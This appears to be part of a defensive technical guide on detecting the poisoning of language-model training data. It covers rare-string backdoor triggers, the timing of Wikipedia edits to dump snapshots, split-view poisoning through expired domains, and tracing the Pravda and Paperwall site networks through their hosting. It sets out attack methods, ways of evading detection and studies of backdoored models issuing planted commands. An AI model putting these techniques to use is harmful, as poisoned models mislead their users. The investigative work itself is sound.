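10^13 / (1.4 × 10^14) ≈ 0.07

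The probability of 250 occurrences by chance would be about 1 in 10^780. An investigator who examines every string is more likely to find one that is frequent by chance, but even the most frequent ten-letter string would probably occur only eight times, so a string with 250 occurrences is not an accident.

That conclusion is very weak evidence of planting, though. The word "government" also has ten letters, so its expected number of occurrences under random typing is 0.07 as well. The calculation rules out random typing, but the realistic alternative to planting is that people had an ordinary reason to repeat the string.

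Part numbers and invented brand names are the most common case. Hundreds of shops may list the same spare part. Its number will be rare overall but appear on many hosts with the same specifications every time, so it passes all three steps of the search with a high PMI.

Canary strings look even more like triggers. A canary is a random string that researchers put into test questions so that developers can find those documents and leave them out of training. The blog post *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (jmason.ie, 2024) reports that both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the base version of GPT-4 could reproduce the canary of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. This suggests that documents with the string got into training data, though they may only have been pages that discuss the canary. Dataset builders also make their own canaries. *MADLAD-400* (2023), which presents a multilingual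 dataset, describes 80,400 strings generated to study what models memorize. They bear little resemblance to natural text, and some are fully random. Anyone who searches a finished dataset should first ask its builders for a list of such strings.

A search of a raw crawl for Latin-looking phrases like the Pythia and Gaperon triggers would bring up many unfinished pages that web designers filled with "Lorem ipsum", a Latin-looking placeholder text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) notes that the builders of C4 discarded every page that contained "Lorem ipsum". Research on triggers also causes false alarms. Anthropic printed the keyword from the 250-document experiment in its article about the study, and anyone who quotes the keyword spreads it to another host.

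The text around a string helps to tell these cases apart:

| String | Text before it | Text after it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the 250-document experiment | Unrelated from page to page | Always gibberish |
| Part number | Similar product pages | The same specifications |
| Benchmark canary | Unrelated test material | Unrelated test material |
| Placeholder text | Page templates | More placeholder text |

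A string is suspicious when it occurs in unrelated texts on many hosts, the same abnormal kind of text follows it, and nothing about the string explains why. Some innocent pages will still fit this pattern. For example, a faulty program that turns the rest of a page into garbage after a certain symbol would produce it on every site that uses the program. Souly and colleagues note that methods that look for anomalies in a model's input can raise false alarms because real data contains many anomalies. The investigator still has to visit the pages and find out who publishes them.

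### Triggers made of ordinary words

A phrase made of everyday words can still be rare. If three words each make up one in 100,000 words of text and occur independently, a text of 10^13 characters should contain them consecutively in a given order about 0.002 times on average. The search would find 250 repetitions of such a phrase as easily as 250 repetitions of a random string.

A common phrase is much harder to detect as a trigger. Suppose a phrase occurs in a million ordinary documents, and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, contain the kind of text the planter wants to associate with it. Another 250 planted documents raise the number to 1,250, which gives a PMI of only 0.3. A significance test on just this phrase and this kind of text would detect the increase, since chance variation is only about 32 documents. But the rate at which ordinary phrases appear with that kind of text can easily differ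 by a quarter because of subject or style, so a search across millions of phrases would also find many ordinary ones with the same score.

The same dilution makes a common phrase a poor trigger when there are only a few planted documents. In their study of agents, Hu and colleagues also tested a trigger that occurs naturally on a certain company's computers, which was any file path containing the company's name. The largest model issued the planted command on 92.7% of prompts with this trigger, compared with 10.5% for the rare string, and it responded equally well to paths that were not in the planted documents. The two figures come from different kinds of prompts, so the ordinary wording may not account for the whole difference.

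Hu and colleagues conclude that file-path triggers leave little for filters that look for signatures or anomalies to detect. That may be too pessimistic for their own attack. They tested file paths only when planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens, about half a million documents, and used the rare string for all smaller amounts. A path that is normal on one company's computers may also be unusual on the web. And the planted documents all contained a command with the same web address, a fixed string that an index can count and trace to the hosts where it appears. Installation instructions for popular software also repeat addresses, so an investigator would have to check what the address leads to.

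Some triggers have no fixed wording. Souly and colleagues list earlier experiments in which a model responded to a sentence structure, a writing style or a mention of events after its training. Graf and colleagues planted opinions about car brands, which contain no rare string because the brand names and the praise are both common on the web. When they had planted texts rewritten automatically, as some developers do to produce training data, the unnatural strings lost their effect, but about two thirds of the brand claims kept their meaning. Opinions written without question and answer labels shifted the largest raw model about as much as labelled ones, though this effect also disappeared after instruction tuning.

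*Winter Soldier* (2025) describes an attack in which the trigger never appears in the training data, so counting strings in that data cannot find it. The paper's examples of planted text are visibly garbled, however, so a filter for unnatural language might catch them.

An investigator who finds no candidates in the corpus can examine the trained model. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests five-word sequences from Google Books as possible triggers. Each sequence occurs at least 40 times in a collection that covers about 4% of all books ever published, so the method suits triggers made of ordinary English and would miss an invented word.

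*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes how to find a trigger in a fine-tuned model without running it. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic calculated from the model's weights. One of the trigger's tokens often ranks first out of 49,152 or more. An investigator can then look up that token in a corpus index to see which sites use it unusually. However, the paper also shows that an attacker who controls the fine-tuning and knows the statistic can suppress this trace without weakening the backdoor.

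Backdoors from pretraining may also be hard to isolate inside a model. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ranked the Gaperon models' attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens) by their importance for the trigger and, separately, for the ordinary choice of output language. Between three and six of the top ten heads were the same in both rankings. The trigger had no separate mechanism that an investigator could look for, although the researchers hope the overlap itself will help with detection.

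## Publication timed to crawl snapshots

A false edit to a popular Wikipedia article may last only a few minutes before another editor reverts it. If a dataset builder copies the article during those minutes, the edit stays in the dataset permanently. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how an attacker could arrange this, a method they called frontrunning. Frontrunning may leave no repeated text or rare string, but the times of the edits can reveal it.

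### How an attacker could time an edit

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, forbids crawlers to scrape the live site and instead publishes dumps, which are snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. At the time of the study, a dump of the English Wikipedia began on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel, each reading its share of the articles in order of ID number. The run took nearly a day, so two articles could enter the same dump many hours apart.

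Each dump proceeded at about the same pace as the one before. An attacker could therefore estimate when a dump would read article i from the time that the previous dump took to reach it:

t(i) ≈ t(start) + [t(i, previous) − t(start, previous)]

Wikimedia published when each dump started but not when it read each article. Carlini and colleagues worked out the read times from the edit histories. If a dump contains an edit from 14:10 but lacks one from 16:00, it read the article between those times. Neighboring articles in the same queue narrow the interval, because the program read them one after another. The researchers fitted a straight line through the intervals of each queue, which gave times at most 27 minutes off on average. Most of their predictions for the next dump were right to within about 30 minutes.

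They also estimated how long a bad edit lasts. They took all edits from January 2021 to June 2022, identified reversions by phrases in the editors' comments, and assumed that each reversion undid the edit just before it. About half of the reversions came within five minutes, but roughly 32% took more than an hour.

The researchers then estimated how many articles an attacker could poison with one attempt on each. If the attacker makes every edit at a fixed offset a from the predicted time, the proportion that succeeds is

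A(a) = (1/N) × Σ [1 − P(reverted before the dump reads article i)] × [1 if the edit is in time, 0 if it is late]

where N is the number of articles. The best offset gave 6.5%. This is much lower than 32% because the researchers knew each reading time only as an interval. They counted an edit as late if it came after the beginning of the interval, and required it to survive until the end. They also ignored repeated attempts on the same article. On the other hand, Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive addresses, so the researchers did not expect anyone to poison 6.5% of the encyclopedia.

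The estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of these editions were more exposed than the English one. Small editions take less time to dump and change less between dumps, so the reading times are easier to predict. Very low estimates for some small editions, such as Slovak and Slovenian, may only mean that there were too few edits to work out the intervals.

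All these figures come from edit histories. Carlini and colleagues made no edits, because they considered it unethical to test the attack on Wikipedia. They proposed two defences and reported the weakness to Wikimedia researchers, who acknowledged it. If Wikimedia captured the articles for a dump in random order over 24 hours, about 90% of malicious edits that lasted 2.5 hours would miss the dump. Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply the reversions that trusted editors made in the meantime.

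### Wikipedia's dumps in 2026

Wikimedia has since changed its dumps, apparently for other reasons. *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Wikimedia's public task tracker, Phabricator, records a decision of 12 January 2026 to release files from a new export system and end the mid-month dumps. The entry describes the new files as more stable and doesn't mention frontrunning. The changes it lists don't include a random reading order or a holding period.

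Dumps now run only on the 1st of the month, as a developer confirms in Wikimedia Phabricator's *SQL metadata files problem*. An attacker therefore has one opportunity a month instead of two, but a successful edit stays in the latest dump longer.

The new system exports the text from a table in Wikimedia's data store, according to another entry on Wikimedia Phabricator. If the export uses the table as it stood at a single moment, all articles have the same cut-off, and an attacker no longer has to estimate a time for each one. If the table lags behind the live site by varying amounts, the cut-off is harder to guess.

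Part of the old system also remains in use. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page marks the old text dumps as deprecated and points users to the new exports, but a developer wrote in the January entry that there was no plan to remove one of the old files, which contains the current articles and templates. The foundation's commercial service also supplies regularly updated copies. Anyone investigating an edit from 2026 therefore has to find out which of these sources the dataset builder used, because each may have a different cut-off.

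### Testing edits against the snapshot

An investigator can calculate the delay between each suspect edit and when the dump captured the article. These delays should cluster near zero for a frontrunner and spread across the whole interval between dumps for someone who ignores the dumps. The finished dump shows which edits it contains, so the investigator knows more than the attacker did.

With two dumps a month, the interval averaged about 15 days, or 360 hours. Suppose that 5 of an editor's 10 edits fell in the last hour before their articles' snapshots. If each edit is equally likely to fall at any time, independently of the others, the probability of at least 5 such edits is about

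252 × (1/360)^5 ≈ 4 / 10^11

where 252 is the number of ways to choose 5 edits out of 10. The reading times are uncertain by up to half an hour or so, and an investigator who allows for this with a window of two hours gets about 1.3 in a billion.

Someone who searches many editors for the pattern must correct for the number of searches. Among 100,000 editors, the probability that at least one produces it by accident is still only about 4 in a million. A milder pattern doesn't survive the correction. The probability that an editor makes 2 or more of 10 edits in the last hour by accident is 0.00034, so about 34 of the 100,000 would do so.

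The calculation also assumes that the edits are independent, which is often wrong because people edit in sessions. If all five late edits came from one evening's work, they count as little more than one event with a probability of 1 in 360. One session can easily precede the snapshots of several articles because, according to a developer on Wikimedia Phabricator, the old system generated its page lists in 27 parts at once.

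A safer comparison is to keep the edit times fixed, move the snapshot times back by one week, two weeks and so on, and count the late edits each time. Shifting by whole weeks preserves the effect of the editor's usual days and hours. If the true times give a higher count than any of 50 shifted ones, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 51. This is much weaker evidence than 4 in 10^11, but it doesn't depend on the edits being independent.

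A biased sample of edits can make ordinary vandalism look timed to the dump. Vandals edit Wikipedia constantly, so every dump captures some of their edits. An edit that lasts 2.5 hours has a 0.7% chance of being online when the dump reads its article, so about 700 of 100,000 such edits would end up in the dump by chance. All 700 would have been made less than 2.5 hours before the dump read the article, because earlier ones would already have been reverted. An investigator who examined only reverted edits that reached the dump would mistake every vandal for a frontrunner. The test has to include the suspect's other edits, especially those that missed the dump.

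Routine work on the 1st of the month can also look suspicious, such as an editor updating monthly statistics or a bot starting a maintenance job at midnight. Every regular dump since January 2026 has started on the 1st, so routine work is harder to rule out than it was for a dump on the 20th. In the old dumps, the order in which articles were read helps distinguish routine edits from frontrunning. A frontrunner has to edit each article shortly before it is read, even if the reads are ten hours apart, whereas a maintenance bot works through its own list. Edits that follow the dump's order across a whole day are therefore much harder to explain as routine. This check would no longer work if the new exports have a single cut-off.

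Even a reliable test would detect only edits that needed precise timing. A plausible false statement in a neglected article may stay online for months and enter several dumps, no matter when its author added it.

### Why Common Crawl is harder to time

Common Crawl's snapshots have no fixed starting day. *Privacy at Scale* (2020), which describes a collection of privacy policies, used one that ran from 19 to 27 May 2019. Carlini and colleagues mention another that ran from 24 September to 8 October 2022, and the August 2026 crawl began on the 7th. The snapshots are also only approximately monthly. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), a study of how sites try to keep AI crawlers out, counts 15 consecutive snapshots between October 2022 and October 2024, or roughly one every seven weeks.

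An attacker who knew the dates would still not know when the crawler would reach a particular page. Common Crawl uses harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate a domain from the others, to help choose which domains to revisit and which new ones to add. It may also visit a site several times for one snapshot. If a page is online for one random hour of a 14-day crawl, a single visit has about a 1 in 336 chance of falling within that hour.

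Most attackers don't need to time publication to a crawl. Carlini and colleagues point out in their appendix that nobody moderates Common Crawl the way editors moderate Wikipedia. Someone who controls a domain, for example by buying an expired one, can leave the planted text online for every future crawl. Precise timing would matter mainly for comments or edits on other people's sites, where a moderator may delete them.

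A site can also generate a page when a crawler requests it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found 704 captures of such pages, with 564 different texts, in the six Common Crawl snapshots from January to June 2026. Of these, 511 came from the Nepenthes maze, 179 from a similar trap built by a blogger, and 14 from Poison Fountain, a service that supplies deliberately faulty text and code. If a generated page contains the current time, as the maze page in FineWeb did, its date will match the crawler's visit exactly. Many weather pages and share price tables also print the current time, so a close match between a page's date and its capture time is not evidence of planting unless something else shows that the page existed only for crawlers.

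### Has anyone done it?

No campaign timed to a snapshot appears to have been documented in the wild. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They searched for one by looking for images that had changed after a domain passed to a new owner, a method that could not have found frontrunning on Wikipedia. *Anti-AI in the Wild* documents deliberately faulty pages in Common Crawl, but these were generated when the crawler requested them, so no one had to predict when it would visit.

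The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a reverted frontrun edit looks like any other vandalism in the article's history unless someone compares its timestamp with the dump times.

One edit that involved the Pravda network shows no sign of such timing. VIGINUM found that on 23 December 2023 a user added two articles from the French Pravda site as sources to a French Wikipedia article on a naval operation in the Red Sea. If the French edition followed the schedule of the 1st and the 20th, a dump had started three days earlier and the next was nine days away, which made it a poor date for someone who expected a quick reversion. The Wikipedia article was only a day old, so the user may simply have wanted to reach people following the news.

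### Bursts in publication

Most sites have no dump schedule to compare with their publication dates. An investigator can still look for periods when a site, or a set of pages about one claim, suddenly published faster than usual. Jon Kleinberg's burst detection method (2002) does this without a fixed daily threshold. It models a stream as switching between a normal state and a burst state with a higher rate, and finds the sequence of states that best explains the gaps between publications. Every switch into a burst carries a penalty, so chance fluctuations don't count as bursts.

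For n articles published over a time T, the burst state explains the gaps better than the normal state by

n × ln(s) − (s − 1) × r × T

where r is the normal rate and s is the factor by which a burst exceeds it. The method reports a burst if this score is larger than the penalty, which is commonly the natural logarithm of the number of articles in the whole stream.

Suppose a site publishes 1,000 articles in 100 days, an average of 10 a day, and s is 2. The penalty is 6.9. A day with 30 articles scores 30 × 0.69 − 10, or 10.8, and counts as a burst. A day with 20 articles scores only 3.9, but two such days in a row score 7.7 and count as a burst. The method can therefore detect a modest increase if it lasts.

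News events are the most common innocent cause. After an earthquake or an election result, thousands of independent writers publish on the same subject within hours. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026), a paper on planted documents in the collections that chatbots search, argues that a filter which examines only incoming documents can't distinguish coordinated poisoning from real demand for a topic. It suggests monitoring searches instead and raising an alarm when one tight group of recently added documents dominates the top results for a query. A breaking story covered mostly by agency copy could also set off this alarm, so an investigator would still have to check where the documents came from. The paper treats separating organic from injected demand over time as an unsolved problem.

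Bulk imports produce even sharper peaks. A newspaper that moves to new software may stamp twenty years of articles with the date of the move, and a library may put a whole collection online in one afternoon. Older crawls often reveal a software move because they contain the same articles from before the new date, but they can't help with a collection that was not online before.

The German Pravda site had such a peak at its launch. Its first article appeared on 23 June 2023, and VIGINUM counted 1,687 articles the next day. That was about five times the average for the five Pravda sites, which published 152,464 articles between 23 June and 19 September, or about 343 per site per day. During that period, only pravda-en had a busier day, with 1,734 articles on 18 August. The other four sites published nothing on 24 June, and VIGINUM suggests that the operator may have been testing the system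 before gradually launching them.

The fact that the other four sites published nothing adds little support to this reading, since their domains were registered only that day. The operator may also have loaded a backlog of old articles so that the German site wouldn't look empty. The articles' sources could help to decide between these explanations, because a backlog should consist largely of Telegram posts and agency reports from earlier weeks, while a test of the live system should contain mostly new material. Neither explanation involves a crawl snapshot, and a site that had opened the day before probably had too few links from other domains for Common Crawl to find it. A genuine news site could have a similar peak for the same reasons.

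### Steady posting around the clock

On Telegram, the Pravda channels posted at a nearly constant rate. VIGINUM examined posts up to 19 September 2023 and found that the French channel had posted at least once in every hour of the day, but never more than nine times in one hour. Over the whole period, it published an average of 149 posts for each hour of the day between 1 and 6 a.m. and 506 for each of the other hours. The difference was much smaller on the English channel, which averaged 593 posts for each nighttime hour and 684 for each daytime hour.

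The limit of nine posts an hour is better evidence of automation than the posting at night, which a newsroom with shifts could also manage. The English channel averaged about eight posts an hour. If posts arrived at random at that rate, about 28% of hours would contain ten or more. VIGINUM found only two such hours, with ten posts each, and suspects an automation error caused them. A program that holds back any post above the limit and releases it later would produce this pattern. It could also explain why the English channel hardly slowed down at night, when the program would have been releasing posts held back during the day.

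Burst detection would find little in a stream of pages published at a nearly constant rate. An investigator has to look for unusual regularity instead, such as a ceiling on the hourly count or the lack of an overnight drop. Both are also normal for the automatic feed of a news agency or a weather service, so they are evidence of a program but do not show who runs it or why. An operator who publishes steadily all day also does not need to predict when a crawler will come, since there will be new pages whenever it does.

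## Shared hosting, domain registration and site code

Investigators compare several sites' servers, registration records and code to find out whether one party controls them. They call a technical trait a pivot if it leads from one site to others under the same control.

### The main pivots

A site's IP address is the number that identifies the server delivering its pages. The domain name system (DNS) translates a name such as example.com into that number. Some companies log these translations, and investigators can use the logs, called passive DNS, to see which domains pointed to an address in past years. Every address belongs to an autonomous system, a network under one organisation's control. Two sites on the same address may share a server, but sites that share only an autonomous system may have no connection beyond using the same hosting company.

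A domain's registration record shows when it was registered and which company, called the registrar, sold it. Domains bought in bulk often have registration times close together. In the second part of its report on Portal Kombat, VIGINUM counted 25 registrations on 2 December 2013, less than three minutes apart, and 30 within a few minutes on 29 November 2018. Domains registered in the same minute may be unrelated, since a registry that adds 100,000 domains a day adds about 70 every minute. The bursts VIGINUM found are stronger evidence of a connection because the domains in them became local news portals of the same design.

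A TLS certificate lets a browser set up an encrypted connection and check that it has reached the right domain. One certificate can cover many domains, and it lists them all. Public logs keep the certificates of sites that have since gone offline.

Many sites also contain visitor-statistics or advertising code that includes an account ID from a company such as Google. A shared advertising ID is especially strong evidence that sites are connected, because the income goes to the account holder and a stranger has little reason to use the ID.

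A site's files and server settings can also link it to other sites. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, converts each site's favicon (the small icon in a browser tab) into a number called a hash and finds other sites with the same hash. Investigators can compare page templates (the layout, menus and style names that a site's pages share) and server headers (lines that a server sends with each page, such as the name of its software).

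Every pivot can match for innocent reasons, many of which Bellingcat's *The Information Laundromat* lists, and most are cheap to avoid:

| Pivot | Innocent reason for a match | How an operator can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | A cheap host puts many customers on one server | Rent a server for each site, or hide them all behind a large intermediary |
| Registration date and registrar | A popular registrar holds a sale | Buy domains months apart from different companies |
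| TLS certificate | A host covers several customers with one certificate | Request one certificate per domain |
| Analytics or advertising ID | A marketing agency uses one account for several clients | Open an account for each site and give up the combined statistics |
| Favicon | Website software comes with a default icon | Change one pixel |
| Page template | Many sites use the same theme | Build and maintain several designs |
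| Server headers | Many servers run the same software | Change the settings or use several hosts |

The extra work of keeping sites separate is usually a bigger obstacle than the money. An operator with one server and one template can update every site at once. At an assumed $5 a month per server, separate servers for all 193 Portal Kombat sites would cost about $11,600 a year. The operator also has to separate the sites from the first day, because web archives and passive DNS preserve early mistakes.

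How much a match proves depends on how many other sites have the same value:

likelihood ratio = P(match | same operator) / P(match | different operators) ≤ 1/f

Here f is the share of comparable sites with that value. If 5% of news sites use a certain hosting company, the ratio for two sites that share it can't exceed 20. Even a rare value produces false leads in a search of the whole web. Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot contains 33.1 million registered domains, so searching it for a trait found on one in 100,000 unrelated sites would return about 331 unrelated domains.

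### From five sites to 193

VIGINUM started with pravda-fr.com and found four similar sites, aimed at German, Polish, Spanish and English speakers. All five had the same HTML structure, design, sections and types of outgoing links. Four of the domains were registered on 24 June 2023 and the German one in February. They also shared an IP address on a server in Russia, although VIGINUM doesn't explain how it found that address until a later step.

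The design of the five Pravda sites resembled that of sites VIGINUM had detected earlier, most of which were named after a Ukrainian city, followed by "-news.ru". VIGINUM identified 41 of these earlier sites, all with a logo in their source code made of the text "ZOV", letters that Russian forces have painted on their vehicles. They also had the same favicon as the Pravda sites, which was a good reason to investigate a link but weak proof of one, because anyone can copy an icon.

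The 41 sites used three IP addresses, all beginning with 178.21.15, and VIGINUM tested whether the Pravda sites were in the same block. One server can hold many sites, so a browser's request includes the name of the requested site. VIGINUM sent a request for pravda-fr.com to each of 255 addresses in the block and found the site at 178.21.15.85, the address that all five Pravda sites shared. VIGINUM calls this the "real" address, which implies that the public DNS record pointed to an intermediary. Content delivery networks (CDNs), which deliver copies of pages from their own servers, commonly hide a site's host this way.

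The test is stronger evidence than the icon because VIGINUM chose the block before it knew the result. If the hosting company, Reg.ru, had 100 such blocks with equal numbers of sites, an unrelated customer's site would have had a 1% chance of being in this one. VIGINUM also notes that both groups were in the same autonomous system, but this adds almost no evidence because addresses in one small block normally belong to the same network. VIGINUM concluded "with a high degree of confidence" that both groups were part of the same digital infrastructure.

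VIGINUM then used the Pravda sites' IP addresses to identify the 147 older portals. It is more cautious about these, writing only that their similarities suggest a common administrator. Some of the portals were on servers that sent a characteristic E-Tag, a code that browsers use to check whether a file has changed. VIGINUM found this code, which begins 640ba6a8-d9c, on at least nine addresses. If the servers ran nginx, a common web server program, the code represents a file of 3,484 bytes last modified on 10 March 2023 at 21:52:40 UTC. The match could come from an administrator copying one file to all the servers or from a hosting company installing the same standard files on its customers' servers, so an investigator should check whether unrelated customers' servers also send the code.

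None of these steps produced a name, but VIGINUM found one in archived copies of the older portals. Some footers from 2014 contained an email address that belonged to Tigerweb's founder, Yevgeni Shevchenko, and some from 2016 had the company's logo beside the Russian words for "development and technical support". Tigerweb also puts its logo in the footers of websites it builds for businesses in catering, sport, medicine and transport, so matching sites by logo alone would wrongly link those businesses to the propaganda network. VIGINUM established that Tigerweb built and administered the portals, but suspects that the company worked for someone else, whom it could not identify.

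VIGINUM also compared the portals' creation dates with those of Inforos, a group of sites that the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence. Both groups grew little between the end of 2013 and the end of 2018. VIGINUM presents the connection only as a hypothesis. The comparison is weak because, as VIGINUM notes, Shevchenko took another job during that period and then set up Tigerweb.

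### Paperwall

The decisive link in *PAPERWALL* (2024), a report by Citizen Lab, a research laboratory at the University of Toronto, was an advertising ID. The Italian newspaper *Il Foglio* had exposed six sites that posed as Italian news outlets and pointed to an IP address belonging to Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Citizen Lab gave that address little weight on its own because anyone with a verified identity, a mobile phone number and a payment card can rent a server from Tencent.

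Passive DNS records showed that over two years the six domains had each pointed to at least one of three IP addresses, one at Amazon and two at Tencent. Citizen Lab searched for every domain that had used these addresses since April 2018 and counted 74, although its published list repeats many names and contains only 49 different ones. It considered four doubtful because they had been on the addresses before or after the rest. One seemed to belong to a legitimate business that arrived two months after the last suspicious site had left. Cloud companies give old addresses to new customers, so an investigator has to check whether two sites were on an address at the same time.

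The three addresses had fewer than 100 domains between them, though each could have held thousands. Citizen Lab took this as a possible sign of a single operator. The dates also suggest one, since the last record on the Amazon address is from 6 July 2023 and the first on a Tencent address is from 7 July. A hosting company may move all its customers to a new address, but it's unlikely to move them to a competitor. Domains that move together from one hosting company to another are therefore better evidence of common control than domains that only share an address.

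Citizen Lab repeated the search with 18 Korean-language sites that South Korea's National Cyber Security Center had exposed, and eventually identified 123 domains aimed at 30 countries. Their owner registered them in waves, with nine for Japan in July 2020, then others for Korea, Europe and Latin America. All the sites used WordPress, the most common website software, with the same popular page builder. More unusually, 110 of the 123 had an author named Tina, Chunqt, Sophia or Peter. Tina and Peter are common names, but it is hard to explain by chance why Chunqt appeared only on Asian sites, Sophia only on European ones and Peter only on Russian ones.

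The Korean agency had attributed 18 sites to Haimai, a public relations firm in Shenzhen. According to Citizen Lab, the agency had relied mainly on advertisements in which Haimai offered to place paid articles on the sites. The advertisements were not enough to attribute the sites to Haimai, because Citizen Lab found three other companies that sold placements on them. *Focus 3* (2025), from the French military research institute IRSEM, describes stronger Korean evidence. Analysts traced texts that Haimai had fed into newswires and that the sites then republished automatically.

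Citizen Lab linked the network to Haimai through the code of the two oldest domains, updatenews.info and wdpp.org, which contained the same Google AdSense ID as Haimai's official website. Citizen Lab considers this proof that the same operators set up both domains and Haimai's site. The ID directly connects only these two of the 123 domains to Haimai. The link to the rest depends on traits such as the usernames and on shared addresses, such as the one these two domains had in common with 16 others. As with Tigerweb's footers, the evidence identifying the company came from the operator's early work.

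Ninety-eight of the Paperwall domains linked to Times Newswire, an anonymous press release site. Times Newswire was in the same autonomous system as those domains and used WordPress with the same page builder. Citizen Lab still declined to attribute it to Paperwall's operators, because it might be an independent service used by several campaigns.

A shared template has the same weakness. Graphika's *Glass Onion* describes fake news sites where several Chinese marketing and public relations firms placed material. Many of them used the same template, which may help to find whoever built the sites but can't show which firm placed a particular article or who paid for it.

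### The Information Laundromat's three tiers

Investigators can automate the first comparison with the Information Laundromat, a free tool that the Alliance for Securing Democracy developed with the University of Amsterdam and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Besides searching for copied text, it extracts indicators from a list of domains and looks for matches among them and in a stored collection of about 10,000 domains. GIJN's *Look Inside the Open Source ‘Information Laundromat’ Tool for Examining Website Content* describes how the tool ranks the matches:

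| Tier | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usually unique to one owner, or strong evidence of who runs a site | Analytics IDs, ownership verification codes, certificates |
| 2 | Moderate evidence | Neighbouring IP addresses, the same autonomous system, similar lists of advertising partners |
| 3 | Weak unless combined with better evidence | The same website software, style names, registrar or creation date |

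The tiers are only a rough guide because they rank types of indicator, while the rarity of the particular value matters more. Bellingcat places a domain's suffix, such as .com, in the first tier and WordPress usernames in the third, so two sites ending in .com count as a better match than two sites with the username Chunqt. Bellingcat is more sensible in its comments on the individual indicators, where it warns that a suffix rarely proves anything and says that an unusual username on several sites strongly suggests common ownership or staff.

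Innocent sites can also match on many indicators for a single reason. For example, two unrelated shops that use the same CDN may share an IP address and a certificate, both in the first tier, as well as a network block and an autonomous system, both in the second. All four matches result from each shop's separate choice of the same CDN. To find the server behind the CDN, an investigator can search passive DNS for addresses the site used before joining it, or test a suspected host directly, as VIGINUM did.

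Sharing a cheap host has much the same effect, except that the address really is the server's. If a count of the domains at that address turns up thousands of unrelated businesses, f is large and the match is weak evidence.

A popular WordPress theme can produce many third-tier matches because it supplies the style names, the scripts and sometimes the favicon. The tool reports style names only if more than 90% of them match, but two sites using the same theme can easily exceed that. An investigator can install a clean copy of the theme and ignore everything it contains. Matches in the remaining code, such as the "ZOV" logo, are stronger evidence of a connection.

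Peter Benzoni, who developed the tool, told GIJN that it is meant for finding leads and "not supposed to automate your investigation". The tool's page, *The Information Laundromat*, warns that its text search can't establish where a text originated or whether two sites that publish it are connected.

### Classifying sites by infrastructure alone

Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, tested how well a program could identify disinformation sites without analyzing their articles. They counted a site as disinformation if it looked like a news outlet but departed significantly from journalistic standards, including satire that readers could easily mistake for news. This category is broader than planted content, since such a site need not belong to a network or target crawlers.

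The researchers collected 551 disinformation sites, 553 genuine news sites and 555 sites of other kinds. They recorded 33 features of each site: 18 from its domain, nine from its certificate and six from its hosting. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to sort the sites into the three classes.

Disinformation sites more often used cheap registrars such as Namecheap and newer suffixes such as .news. Genuine news sites tended to have older domains and registrars that specialise in business customers. They also had more domains on their certificates, because a parent company often covers all its newspapers with one certificate. A shared certificate therefore often indicated a legitimate publisher, although some disinformation sites also had many domains on theirs because their cheap hosts put several customers on one certificate. The server's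 country did little to distinguish the classes, because most sites in every class were hosted in the United States.

On this collection, the model achieved an AUC of 0.95 for disinformation. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random disinformation site higher than a random site of any other kind, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Domain features contributed most, and certificates by themselves contributed little.

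Hounsel and colleagues then ran the model for five days on 1,326,151 websites from new domain registrations, new certificates, Twitter and Reddit. They checked 300 of the sites by hand, 100 from each class the model had assigned. Only about 5 of the 100 sites classed as disinformation were correctly labelled, a precision of 5%. With a sample of this size, the true precision could be from about 2% to 11%.

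The researchers give three possible reasons for the fall. First, disinformation sites made up a third of the collection but are rare on the web as a whole, and this difference alone could explain it. A model that flags 90% of disinformation sites and 5% of all others has a likelihood ratio of 18, but if only one site in 343 is disinformation, 19 out of 20 flags will be false. Second, infrastructure changes, so old examples become less useful. Third, only about a third of the disinformation sites in the collection were still online, compared with all of the news sites. The researchers had to reconstruct the offline sites' features from archives, so the model may partly have learned to recognise sites that were offline.

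Hounsel and colleagues still consider a precision of 0.05 good enough for a system in which people check the flagged sites. They dismissed false alarms quickly and found two disinformation sites that nobody had publicly reported. But someone who blocked every flagged site would block about 19 other sites for each disinformation site.

They also argue that many of the most important features are hard to avoid. Their example is the domain's lifespan, because an operator must either plan far ahead or buy an established domain. This is a weak example, since lifespan ranked only 22nd of the 33 features. The most important feature was a word such as "herald" or "tribune" in the domain name, which an operator could remove for free, though the site would lose some credibility as a news outlet.

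### Domains that change owners

An existing domain that is sold leaves a different signature from a newly registered one. Its owner changes and then its content, while the address and the links to it stay the same. Carlini and colleagues examined how an attacker could exploit this in what they call split-view poisoning.

Some image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so users must download the images from the original sites. If a domain expires, a new owner can put a different image at the old address. Anyone who downloads the dataset later gets the new image with the old caption, rather than the image the dataset's builders checked. Common Crawl is not vulnerable to this attack in the same way, because its snapshots contain the text itself.

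The researchers estimated that an attacker could have bought domains hosting at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset they examined for $60 a year. In LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. When the team replaced 1,000 images in its own copy and trained a model on it, the model gave a targeted image the attacker's chosen label in 60% of cases.

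Dataset maintainers can prevent this by publishing a hash of every image, so that downloaders can reject any image that has changed. However, a harmlessly resized image also fails the check. Six of the ten datasets in the original study have adopted such hashes, according to the paper.

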